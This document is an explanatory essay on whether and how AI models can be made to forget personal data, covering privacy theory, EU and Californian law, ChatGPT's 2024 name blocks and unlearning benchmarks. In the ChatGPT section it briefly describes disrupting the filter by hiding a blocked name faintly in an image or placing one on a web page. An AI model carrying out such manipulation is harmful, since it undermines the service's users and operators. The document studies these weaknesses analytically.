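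Even so, partial forgetting may work better for Dorian than for Ilse. The fraud allegations against him are false, so the model cannot validly deduce them from the true facts it should still know about his business. The model also learned the allegations in connection with one rare name. If the developer breaks that link, few other routes are likely to lead to them, although a question about entrepreneurs accused of fraud still might.

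Dorian's complaint is less clearly about privacy. Blaauw holds that people can have privacy only about truths. If John tries to hide that his father is a convicted murderer, but his father is not one, John has nothing to keep private. Schneider doubts this. Someone who opens a letter to John containing the false claim, believes it and tells all their friends seems to have wronged John, and defamation does not fully explain how. Defamation claims typically require that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and opening the letter would be wrong even if the reader told nobody. Schneider suggests calling this an attempted privacy violation, or accepting that some falsehoods can diminish privacy. Defamation fits Dorian's case better than John's, because the model spreads the allegations and the developer cannot claim ignorance once Dorian has complained.

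### Do machines owe more forgetting than people?

Aslam and colleagues argue that nobody can reasonably demand that a friend forget an embarrassing evening as if it had never happened. Human memory does not allow it, and under the principle that ought implies can, people have no duty to do the impossible. But a developer can retrain a model without the unwanted data, so the researchers conclude that developers may be obliged to make their models forget more thoroughly than a friend must.

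The principle removes an excuse, but a developer has no duty to do everything it could do for Ilse, so we still need a reason why it should do this. Aslam and colleagues find a possible reason in the work of the philosopher Rima Basu, who argued in 2022 that forgetting can be a moral duty when remembering threatens to unjustly constrain someone's identity or social standing. Courts expunge juveniles' arrest records, and people let their memories of a friend's past bad behaviour fade, because old facts should not define a person for ever.

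A bankruptcy from 2009 seems to fit this description, but the duty may not require exact forgetting. A friend who has let the memory of an episode blur might still recall it if asked directly, and would have done enough by no longer treating it as central to who you are. A system could similarly keep the bankruptcy out of ordinary answers about Ilse. Blocking her legal name would not achieve that, since many of her customers know her as Nordtone.

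The usual objection to retraining is its cost. Aslam and colleagues respond with the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. For version 2.0, the company removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, but it did not remove the work of artists who had objected that the previous version copied their styles. So the company was able to retrain, and chose whose objections to act on. Aslam and colleagues want developers who settle for a weaker mode to explain publicly why the stronger one is not worth its cost.

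The example shows less about individual requests, because Stability AI removed a whole category of images at once, for a new version. A developer that retrained its model separately for each of a thousand requests would have to train a thousand models. If it collected the requests and left the documents out of its next planned model, it would need no extra training runs, though it would still have to find the documents. Ilse would have to rely on a filter until the new model was ready. The old model would remain a problem if people had already downloaded it, as they had with the earlier version of Stable Diffusion.

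Other people's interests are harder to deal with, because more computing power doesn't remove them. Hartzog and Stutzman mention Anil Potti, a former cancer researcher at Duke University, who hired a firm to push unfavourable results down in search engines. The firm's work crowded out coverage of a research scandal and the retraction notices on medical journals' websites, which doctors and patients had good reason to want. Aslam and colleagues ask how to stop powerful people from using unlearning to control what everyone else can find out. This risk favours partial forgetting for some public records, since a journalist who knows what to look for can still find obscure information. It is a weaker reason to keep Ilse's bankruptcy in a chatbot, because anyone with a serious interest in it can consult the court's records.

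### A customer, a stalker and a scoring system

A new customer idly types "Ilse Maren", gets no answer and books her anyway. On Matheson's account, she has kept her privacy relative to him, and by the standard of contextual integrity, no information has flowed inappropriately. A limited access theorist can object that he could still have reached the information by typing "Nordtone", and a control theorist would ask whether Ilse chose this arrangement. Neither objection gives her much reason to complain about this customer, since he was never going to look further.

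Suppose that Ilse is hiding from a former partner, who wants the address of her new workshop. He already knows her trade, her town and her brother's name, so he can search for her without using her name. The filter may even help him. If the chatbot answers questions about every piano tuner in Bergen except one, its refusal suggests that there is something to find. In Blaauw's terms, he moves from a suspicion towards certainty, and Ilse loses privacy although the chatbot has given him no information about her. Because the chatbot cannot identify who is typing, the developer can close the remaining routes to him only by closing them to everyone, including customers who need the address.

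On all four accounts, it is a failure if the abuser finds his victim. Sharma, Kadri and Adler (2026) say in *Brokering Safety* that obscurity is the best hope for many victims of abuse, but they mean much more than blocking a name. Data brokers, companies that sell personal information, can expose people who have changed their names and moved house. A victim has to hide her address, workplace, roommates and anything else that could lead an abuser to her.

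The accounts differ most when no person is looking. A lender's program sends a model a customer number, a postcode, a trade and the age of a business to get a risk score for a loan. The model connects these details with Ilse's bankruptcy and returns a poor score. She pays more for her loan, although nobody typed her name and no employee learned anything about her past.

If only people can belong to the audience, the epistemic accounts imply that she has kept her privacy. If the model counts as a knower, in the functional sense that Aslam and colleagues use, she lost her privacy relative to it during training, and no filter on its answers could restore it. The lender used an old fact in a decision where it may no longer belong, and neither verdict identifies that problem. Contextual integrity does better because it addresses whether information from a 2009 insolvency should still inform a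 lender's decision, and the answer does not depend on whether her name came with it.

In a variant of the case, the model has no information about Ilse, but it has learned from other borrowers that workshops like hers often fail. Barocas and Nissenbaum would still see a threat to her autonomy and to social justice. This complaint is at least as much about fairness as about privacy, and making the model forget Ilse cannot resolve it, because the model learned the pattern from other people.

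## What does the law require a system to forget?

European law can already require a search engine to remove a page from the results for a person's name, while the page stays online and can be found in other ways. This remedy comes from the case of Mario Costeja González. A Google search for his name led to a newspaper's online archive, with announcements of an auction of his property to recover social security debts. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014), the Spanish data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper but upheld the one against Google. Google went to court, and the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

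In *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* (2014), the European Court of Justice ruled that a search engine may have to remove links to such pages from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper lawfully keeps the pages online. Let L(q) be the list of pages that a search engine returns for a query q, n the person's name and u the page. Delisting means that

u ∉ L(n),

while u can stay in L(q) for queries that do not use the name.

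The judges concentrated on names because a name search gives any internet user a structured overview of someone's life, drawn from information the user could otherwise have connected only with great difficulty or not at all. They therefore thought that a link in the results for a name can intrude on the person's privacy more than the page itself does.

Google had argued that people should complain to whoever published the page. The court replied that other websites can easily copy a page, that some publishers are outside the reach of EU law, and that a newspaper may qualify for a journalism exemption when a search engine does not. It also held that a company can lawfully process accurate information at first but lose the right to do so once the information is no longer relevant to the purpose of the processing. The announcements about Costeja González were 16 years old. A person who asks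 for a link to be removed does not have to show that it harms them. Their rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page by searching their name, but there are exceptions, such as when their role in public life justifies keeping the link.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, still describes the remedy this narrowly. Its factsheet for search engines, *Search engine delisting* (2026), warns that delisting erases nothing from the publisher's website and that the page may still come up for keywords other than the name. It is less clear whether delisting covers searches that combine the name with another word. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), an industry group with an interest in a narrow reading, pointed out that courts in several countries had refused to extend it to such searches. If those courts were right, a search engine could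 drop the insolvency notice for "Ilse Maren" and still show it for "Ilse Maren bankruptcy".

Ilse would have a good case against a search engine, because her bankruptcy is 17 years old and she is not a public figure. The search engine could argue that customers have an interest in her record, since she still trades. (Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area.)

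The ruling supports her chatbot developer's name filter less well than it seems to, though the developer might also cite it in the filter's defense. In 2014 a name was the usual way to collect scattered facts about a private person. A chatbot can collect them when asked about "Nordtone" or "Jonas Maren's sister" and write the profile itself, so the court's reason for protecting her name applies to those questions too.

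### What counts as her data

The GDPR, which replaced the law the court was interpreting, gives names no special status. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone can be identifiable directly or indirectly, by a name, an identification number, a location, an online identifier, or factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. Recital 26, in the explanatory text before the articles, adds that the test for whether someone is identifiable should cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. These include singling someone out, which does not require a name.

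The two standards give different results for Ilse:

| What the user supplies | Does delisting by name cover it? | Would an answer about the bankruptcy contain her personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ilse Maren" | Yes | Yes |
| "Ilse Maren bankruptcy" | Disputed | Yes |
| "Nordtone" | No | Yes, because a customer can easily find out who owns it |
| A photograph of her | No | Yes, if the user knows her or can match the picture |
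| "Jonas Maren's sister" | No | Yes, because he has only one |
| "Bergen tradespeople who went bankrupt in 2009" | No | Only if someone could reasonably work out that she is one of them |

The filter removes her name from every answer but leaves her personal data in most of them, because a sentence such as "The owner of Nordtone went bankrupt in 2009" is still about an identifiable woman.

But the test does not cover every conceivable way of identifying someone. Recital 26 lists objective factors such as the cost of identification, the time it takes and the available technology. If only a private detective working for a month could connect a description to Ilse, the description may not identify her in the legal sense. The standard therefore lies somewhere between the name reading of her letter and the person reading, and it can shift. If an AI agent can make the same connection in a minute,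 information that was anonymous when the GDPR came into force could become personal data.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right to erasure on six grounds. A company must erase personal data if it no longer needs them for the original purpose, if the person withdraws the consent the company relied on, if the person successfully objects, if the company processed the data unlawfully, if another law requires erasure, or if the company collected the data when offering online services to a child.

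There are five exceptions. The company can keep the data as far as this is necessary:

- for freedom of expression and information;
- for a legal obligation or a public task;
- for public health;
- for archiving, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair them;
- for legal claims.

Ilse's most promising option is probably to object. Developers who train on public web pages rarely have consent and tend to rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR, which gives her a right to object on grounds relating to her particular situation. The developer must then show compelling reasons to continue. It could cite its users' freedom to receive information, but it would have to explain why they need to know about this bankruptcy now. The newspaper or court that first published the notice might have a stronger justification.

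A more recent ruling helps her more directly than Google Spain. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice decided two cases against the German credit agency SCHUFA. Germany's public insolvency register deleted notices of discharge from debt after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years. The court held that a private agency may not keep this information longer than the public register does. The ruling covered the copy itself, not just one way of finding it. A chatbot developer is not a credit agency, so the ruling does not settle Ilse's case, but a lender could use the chatbot's answer much as it would use a credit report.

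Neither ruling settles whether a filter counts as erasure. The older directive behind Google Spain gave people a right to the "rectification, erasure or blocking" of data, and a name filter fits "blocking" fairly well. Article 17 of the GDPR mentions only erasure, while a separate article covers restricting how a company uses data it keeps. This suggests that a company does not erase data merely by ceasing to show it. But the court in Google Spain described removing a link from a list of results as erasing it from that list. "Erasure" may mean different things for a company that only displays information and one that also holds it.

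### Does a model contain personal data?

A training set containing the insolvency notice clearly holds Ilse's personal data, as does a memory saved from a customer's chat. Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's parameters do too.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and the model keeps numerical relationships between them. The tokens might include "Mar" and "en", but neither identifies Ilse the way a customer number identifies a customer. On this view, she can use her rights against the training documents and against what the chatbot tells people, but not against the model. After training, the law could therefore require the developer to block ways of getting information out of the model, but not to change its parameters.

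The argument about tokens would also imply that a compressed file contains no personal data, because no stretch of it spells out her name. Yet anyone who opens the file can read the notice. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Hamburg had a better argument about effort, which is that some techniques for extracting training data from a model take so much work that hardly anyone is likely to use them. But that argument does not apply to a fact that the chatbot gives to anyone who asks.

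The Irish regulator had asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered that regulators must decide case by case, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

- that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model;
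- that someone obtains such data by querying it, whether or not they mean to.

As in recital 26, the regulator considers the means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more such attempts than one that only a company's employees can use.

The test covers "every person," so a model that reveals everything about one person and nothing about 999,999 others fails it, even though the average risk is one in a million. An average over routes can hide a similar failure, as it did in the benchmark of invented people.

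A filter by itself may reduce only one of the two likelihoods. The EDPB accepts that measures on a model's outputs may make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but notes that they may do nothing to prevent direct extraction by someone who has the model. Ilse's name filter does not even deal with all the queries. If a developer's test attacks fail, the EDPB treats this as evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

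Chatbot developers may find it even harder to show that their models are anonymous. The EDPB treats a model as plainly not anonymous if its purpose includes supplying personal data from the training set to people who ask about a particular person. It then discusses only the other models. It is debatable whether a general chatbot belongs in the first group, but its developer knows that users will ask who people are and trains it to answer.

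Even so, the opinion does not give Ilse all that she needs, because its test is whether a model as a whole is anonymous. A model could fail that test by memorising a politician's home address and still contain nothing about Ilse. The GDPR would then apply to the model, but she would have nothing in it to erase.

It may also disappoint people who object to the use of their data rather than to its disclosure. If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model. A regulator can still punish the unlawful training, but in the EDPB's view it should not affect the model's later use.

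### Identifiable to whom?

The means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone depend on what else they know. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, a European court had to rule on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each author's name. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. Several authors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

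The court held that coded data of this kind are not automatically personal data for everyone who has them. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB could identify the people who wrote the comments, so it had to tell them about recipients when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. Under earlier rulings that the court relied on, data can also become personal when a company that cannot identify someone passes the data to one that can.

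Two organisations with identical copies of an AI model may therefore have different duties. A law firm that runs a downloaded model only to summarise contracts might never be able to connect anything in it to Ilse. Her bank could do so at once, because its customer file lists her trade, postcode and business name. The original developer can less easily argue that it cannot make such connections, because it may still hold the training documents and it offers its chatbot to the public, including Nordtone's customers and people who know Jonas.

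The European Commission then proposed to write a version of this relative test into the GDPR. The proposal is part of its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package that amends the EU's rules on data, cookies and AI to reduce what businesses spend on compliance. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could.

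The member states did not accept that change. On 21 October 2026 they agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording about pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The Council still has to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, so the GDPR's definition has not changed. Keeping that definition would leave the SRB ruling in place, because the judges were interpreting the same definition.

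The position is less protective on training. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) says the Council wants to open up personal data for training AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that creates massive loopholes for AI companies. An easier legal basis for training would weaken any claim that the developer used Ilse's data unlawfully, so she would depend more on her right to object.

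The Commission's original proposal included a clause on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that end up in a training set or a model despite the developer's precautions. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, effectively protect them from being used in outputs or disclosed to others. The clause would thus accept suppression as a substitute for removal, but only if it blocked every way the data could reach an output, so a filter on one name would not be enough.

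### The names ChatGPT would not write

OpenAI had meanwhile tried something close to Ilse's name filter on real people. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Some of these people had an obvious reason to complain about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after it generated a false claim that he had gone to prison over a bribery scheme, which he had in fact helped expose. It had also produced an accusation of sexual harassment against Turley, an American law professor, that cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, said he had used his right to be forgotten. OpenAI said one of its tools had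 flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block within days.

The block stopped ChatGPT from answering questions about a named person. Because it reacted to what ChatGPT was about to write, it also stopped answers to questions that never mentioned the person. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies internet law, described in *The Atlantic* how the chatbot broke down when his name was the answer. In the benchmark's terms, the block interfered with both identity access and attribute access.

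A block that looks for a name does not stop an answer about "the mayor who went to prison for bribery", so ChatGPT could still repeat a false story without the name. Ars Technica found that the model could still write the blocked names in OpenAI's interface for software developers, so the ChatGPT application was evidently suppressing them and OpenAI had not removed them from the model.

The block also affected people who had not requested it. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not get ChatGPT to sort the class list. Other people found a way to abuse the block. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped partway through its response when processing the picture. Someone could also put a blocked name on a web page to keep ChatGPT from discussing the page.

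Delisting is more precise. A search engine removes a particular page from the results for a name and leaves the other pages there, including those about other people with the same name. If u is the page about the auction, delisting takes u out of L(n). ChatGPT's block had roughly the effect of

L(n) = ∅

for everyone called n. It was wider than the remedy in Google Spain because it suppressed harmless information and namesakes too. It also did less than Article 17 would require if the model still held the person's data.

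noyb had raised a similar difficulty in April 2024, in its complaint about the wrong date of birth. OpenAI had said that it could not block the date without also blocking everything else about the complainant, a public figure. For noyb, this was a breach of the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, because OpenAI had set up its European business in Dublin. In March 2025 the Irish regulator said that it had received the file the previous September and was still working on it.

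noyb filed Holmen's complaint in Norway that same month. It directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office did not make the decisions about the product. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false story and adjust the model so that it would stop producing inaccurate results about him. A name block would have stopped the murder story, but it would also have stopped ChatGPT from correctly stating who he is.

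### Erasing someone from a model

If the law does require a developer to change the model, it is unclear whether anyone can do so properly. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed research and regulators' guidance on correcting and erasing personal data in models, and concluded that developers do not yet have the technical means to meet many of the GDPR's requirements.

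The first difficulty is finding the person. The developer has to examine the model itself, because what a model holds can differ from what its training documents contained. Graßhoff and colleagues quote guidance from CNIL, the French regulator, which suggests that it does not generally seem possible today to identify a particular person within a model. A developer could then refuse Ilse's request because it cannot find her, which Graßhoff and colleagues warn could become a dangerous loophole.

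They overstate Article 11 of the GDPR when they read it as prohibiting a company from collecting extra information just to identify someone, and add that it may therefore hinder a search. Under the article, a company is not obliged to collect that information, and there is an exception for people who supply it themselves to use their rights. Ilse can tell the developer that she is Nordtone and Jonas's sister. The developer would then have much less excuse for testing only her legal name.

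Lawyers also disagree about retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues quote a 2023 article by Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, who argue that full retraining is the only method with a theoretically proven guarantee, and that people can therefore demand it under Article 17. CNIL thinks a developer may in principle refuse, because retraining costs so much. Article 17 mentions cost only in connection with telling other companies about a request, so CNIL's position needs some other basis, such as the developer's freedom to run a business. But it would be hard to accept that one person's request could force a developer to repeat an entire training run when the developer could leave her documents out of the next one.

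Unlearning methods that need less computation can create other legal problems. If they make a model less accurate, or damage its answers about some groups of people more than others, they can conflict with other duties to keep a system accurate and fair. They can also expose the person they are meant to protect, because someone with copies of the model from before and after the change can ask both the same questions and compare the answers. Graßhoff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers reconstructed the removed data this way. Ilse could be worse off if a lender who had never heard of her bankruptcy noticed that the model's answers about her had changed.

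Graßhoff and colleagues do not count filters as erasure, and accept them mainly as emergency measures when everything else would be disproportionate.

Their main new point concerns copies. A developer publishes a model, other companies adapt it, and still others build products on the adapted versions. Graßhoff and colleagues call these descendants "models in the dark", because neither Ilse nor the original developer may know that they exist. What the developer has to do depends on how it released the model:

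- If it only runs the model as a service, it can update its own copy.
- If it gave the model to particular companies, it must tell them about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL would also have it send them the new version and, where necessary, require them by contract to use it.
- If it published the model for anyone to download, it must take reasonable steps to inform the others who hold the data. Meta has counted more than a billion downloads of its Llama models, so it could hardly reach everyone.

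They find no comparable duty to pass on a correction when a model has been published. Someone in the position of noyb's first complainant could have a wrong date of birth corrected in the original model and still find the error in models derived from it.

Regulators have said little about any of this in their general work on erasure. For the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests and received answers from 764 organisations. The report, adopted in February 2026, does not discuss AI models, but several of its findings apply to them by analogy. Some organisations masked part of a record or replaced names with codes and treated this as deletion, which the EDPB does not accept. Replacing "Ilse Maren" with "the owner" in a chatbot's answers looks much like this practice. Other organisations let people close an account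 but kept the data behind it, which resembles hiding a fact from the chat window while keeping it in memory.

The EDPB is more flexible about back-ups. Altering a back-up may be inadvisable, since an organisation needs an intact copy after a cyberattack. An organisation that leaves its back-ups unaltered should keep a record of erasure requests and carry them out again, as far as possible, on any system it restores. Developers could likewise apply recorded requests to their training documents before each new run, although the EDPB has not yet explained how long an organisation can wait before it breaches the duty to erase "without undue delay".

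### California's answer

California has settled the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB, at least on paper. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have businesses delete their personal information. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, made clear that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A company therefore cannot argue that a model falls outside the California law merely because it contains numbers instead of sentences.

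But the right is narrower than the European one. It covers only what a business collected from the person, such as the chats a resident typed into a chatbot, and not what the developer found about her on other people's websites. A separate law, the Delete Act, lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, which typically have never dealt with them directly. Neither law treats publicly available information, including information from government records, as personal. If Ilse lived in Sacramento and had gone bankrupt there, her bankruptcy would be in a federal court's public records, so she could not use these laws to make the developer delete it.

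The word "capable" is also open to argument. If a filter blocks every answer about someone, the developer could say that its system is no longer capable of outputting her information, but the underlying model could still output it if someone ran it without the filter. This question doesn't arise with Ilse's filter, because it leaves other routes open.

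## How should a removal target be written down?

An engineer who receives Ilse's letter has to turn her one sentence into input for unlearning software, such as a list of documents, facts or questions. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends that developers tell people how they have interpreted a request, in particular whether they will apply it to the training data or to the model. The removal target is the resulting statement of what the system should forget. Researchers currently write removal targets in four ways.

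### Documents, facts, questions and exams

According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most unlearning requests in the research literature concern particular texts. The developer picks a forget set F out of the training data D and aims for the retraining standard,

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D \ F),

where A is the training procedure and U the unlearning method. This is precise about everything except how to get from the letter to F. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) contrasts the real forget set, which contains only passages that occur in the training data, with an ideal one that also includes every other text with the same information:

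F_ideal = F_real ∪ {x : x carries the same information as some text in F_real}.

Nobody can write out the ideal set, because a sentence can be rephrased in endless ways, and even the real set is hard to find.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied how to stop a model from reciting certain songs and books. This ought to be easy, because the developer knows the exact wording and the model may keep what it knows about the plot or the singer. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters of it, would produce the next 100 with a probability of at least 0.001. Pieces of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents of one training corpus. People have also put its lyrics into computer code, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A new song can also match documents older than itself, as "Red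 Terror" by The Weeknd does because it quotes a poem from 1910.

A list of documents does not determine what a model will forget. Jha and colleagues built forget sets for 50 works by searching for matching text, then applied an unlearning method called SimNPO to six models. Depending on the search method, the number of extractable passages fell by an average of 21% to 22% for the 50 works and 23% to 26% for works that were not targets. When they used the test passages themselves as the forget set, the reductions rose to 99.4% for the targeted works and 86.3% for the others. The unlearning method mattered as much as the choice of documents. With the same forget sets, three methods removed an average of 10.5%, 32.8% and 98.2% of the target passages, and the most effective one also removed 83.5% of the non-target passages.

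A target can also be a set of facts. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, assign each entity e a set of facts K(e). To remove the entities e₁ to eₘ, the developer has to remove

K_f = K(e₁) ∪ … ∪ K(eₘ).

The model should answer "Unknown" to anything in K_f and behave as before on D \ K_f. This is closer to what Ilse asked for than a list of documents, but someone still has to list the facts in K(Ilse). Han and colleagues take their facts from Wikidata, which covers Jackie Chan well but probably has nothing about a piano tuner in Bergen. It is also unclear what such a set should include. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) notes that a request to unlearn Harry Potter could cover only the character's name, or his family and friends as well.

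The facts on the list may also differ from the facts in the model. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls this forget-set misalignment and notes that the developer can miss facts the model has learned or spend effort removing facts it never learned.

Sun and colleagues, who built the benchmark of 60 invented people, define their target by questions. Let Q_u be the questions about the person u, Q_ū the questions about everybody else, M the original model and M⁻ the model after unlearning. They want

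Rec(M⁻, Q_u) ↓ and Util(M⁻, Q_ū) ≈ Util(M, Q_ū),

where Rec measures how much a questioner can still recover about u, and Util how well the model answers about other people. They also describe the questioner, as the other definitions do not. This is someone who can query the model but not look inside it, and who may already have photographs of the person, documents with the name masked, and facts about relatives.

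The downward arrow sets no stopping point, so a drop from 98% to 45% satisfies it. The definition also leaves out people who can examine the parameters, although anyone can download all six models in the experiments. It doesn't specify how many people the developer removes at once, either. Sun and colleagues compared removing one person with removing five, and more information was recoverable after removing five in 16 of 20 comparisons, so a developer with a thousand letters like Ilse's can't rely on a test that removes only one person.

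For concepts and skills, the target is usually an exam B, such as WMDP, alongside a general exam G. Success means

Acc(M⁻, B) ≈ 1/4 and Acc(M⁻, G) ≈ Acc(M, G),

where Acc is the share of correct answers. An exam about facts leaves out whatever a model learned through practice, and the methods that work with sets of facts do not fill this gap. *Confess What You Know* acknowledges that procedural knowledge may need a different formulation from its own, which breaks knowledge into a subject, a relation and an object.

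### Three levels of test

Lizzo and Heck propose that benchmarks test forgetting at three levels, each more demanding than the one before:

- **In-distribution forgetting.** The tester uses the original questions, or others from the same collection. For Ilse, this might be "Did Ilse Maren go bankrupt?", in the same form that the developer used for unlearning.
- **Access-path generalisation.** The tester makes "meaning-preserving changes", for example by paraphrasing the question, translating it, or replacing a name with a picture.
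- **Adversarial recoverability.** The tester tries to get the information back on purpose, with specially constructed prompts, extraction attacks or further training.

Most benchmarks test only the original questions. Lizzo and Heck cite earlier work in which models passed the first two levels and failed the last. They recommend that every claim of forgetting come with a list of the routes testers tried.

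The phrase "meaning-preserving" rules out useful test questions if testers take it strictly. By Frege's standard, "Did the owner of Nordtone go bankrupt?" does not mean the same as the question with Ilse's name. A strict tester would translate the question with her name into five languages but never mention Nordtone. Lizzo and Heck can hardly intend this, since a photograph does not preserve the meaning of a name either. A better requirement is that the new question be about the same person and the same fact.

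Researchers also disagree about which changes count as attacks. RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, groups translated and reversed questions with deliberate tricks, whereas Lizzo and Heck would put a translation on the second level. The distinction matters because a developer might reasonably promise to handle ordinary questions but not attacks. The table gives some of Han and colleagues' RWKU results for the model Llama 3.1 8B, as recall scores between 0 and 1.

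| Type of question | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.725 | 0.098 |
| Question in another language | 0.567 | 0.214 |
| Question with synonyms, often without the name | 0.856 | 0.234 |
| Reversed question | 0.935 | 0.259 |

The model still answers all three kinds of altered question more than twice as well as simple ones. Han and colleagues say their method does worse when a question avoids the person's name. But on the older Llama 3, questions with synonyms scored 0.068, slightly below the 0.092 for simple questions, so this weakness depends on the model.

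### Describing the person to forget

To remove Ilse from a model, the developer has to know which Ilse she is. CNIL accepts that people may need to send more information than they would like, such as a photograph, a pseudonym or the prompts that bring up their data. The developer may use this information only to handle the request. This is a small burden for Ilse, who already advertises as Nordtone, but a woman in hiding would have to give the developer her new name to have it removed.

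The information then stays in the letter, in the forget set and in any filter the developer builds. Some methods that look different from filters have the same problem. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a model's parameters alone and attaches small extra networks to its last few layers. Each one reads the model's internal state and multiplies selected neurons by a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number towards 0 when the text concerns the forget set and towards 1 otherwise. In one experiment it averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on the forget set, and between 0.79 and 0.85 on other text. The extra networks can do this only because they have learned to recognise what the model is supposed to forget.

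This method reduced recall on RWKU's attack questions to 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best competing method. Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is gone and not just harder to reach. That cannot be right, because the original parameters are unchanged and detaching the extra networks restores the old model.

PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that the French regulator prefers general rules against generating personal data over a blacklist of people who have objected. A rule against describing the debts of private individuals would protect Ilse without naming her. It would also affect people who never asked for it, including a tradesman who wants customers to know he has paid his debts.

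Several groups have tried to reduce what the person or the developer has to hand over or keep. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, want to stop asking people for forget sets at all. Someone could intercept the documents, and a malicious user could send in another person's data, or hide text in the forget set that sabotages the model. Their method, MAGE, needs only a name and perhaps a short description. It works as follows:

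1. The program asks the model about the person ten times and keeps the names and events that recur, for famous people those in at least two of the ten answers.
2. It asks about each of these in connection with the person, and so builds a network of what the model associates with them.
3. It follows paths through the network and has the model turn each link into a question and answer for the forget set. It also writes questions about the person's neighbours, which the model should still answer.

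In tests on eight famous people with Llama-2-7B, the most effective version of MAGE lowered recall about them from 0.678 to 0.330. With the same unlearning method, two forget sets that other researchers had built with the help of Wikipedia lowered recall to 0.640 and 0.369. The model's own answers can therefore replace outside documents. But recall about closely related subjects also fell, from 0.690 to 0.404, so much of the forgetting was not specific to the target. When compared against the invented profiles in TOFU, MAGE recovered six of eight attributes and missed the author's gender and the parents' occupations. *Confess What You Know* also builds its forget sets without seeing any data, and on several measures it comes close to a reference method that has the right forget set.

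In MAGE, Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of true statements in the forget set from 0% to 100%, and, oddly, this made hardly any difference. They suggest that it matters more whether the statements fit the model's own patterns than whether they are true. A simpler explanation may be that the model is learning not to produce the target's name, for which a false question works as well as a true one. The answer is always that name, and the unlearning acts only on the answer. In the published example, the question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014 and the answer is Taylor Swift.

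If so, MAGE comes close to the name reading of Ilse's letter. It might stop the model from naming the owner of Nordtone but not from revealing that the owner went bankrupt. Because it starts from her name, it would also miss anything the model has stored under "Nordtone" but not connected to her. In the process, it compiles a file of everything the model associates with her.

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, deal with a later stage. Because unlearning is expensive, companies often collect requests and process them together, and they keep the data in the meantime, sometimes for months. Anyone who breaks into the database during that time can still steal it. The method, called RELOAD, lets the company delete the data at once. It uses the gradient ∇L, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each parameter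 changed slightly. Errors on separate documents add up, so

∇L(F) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(R).

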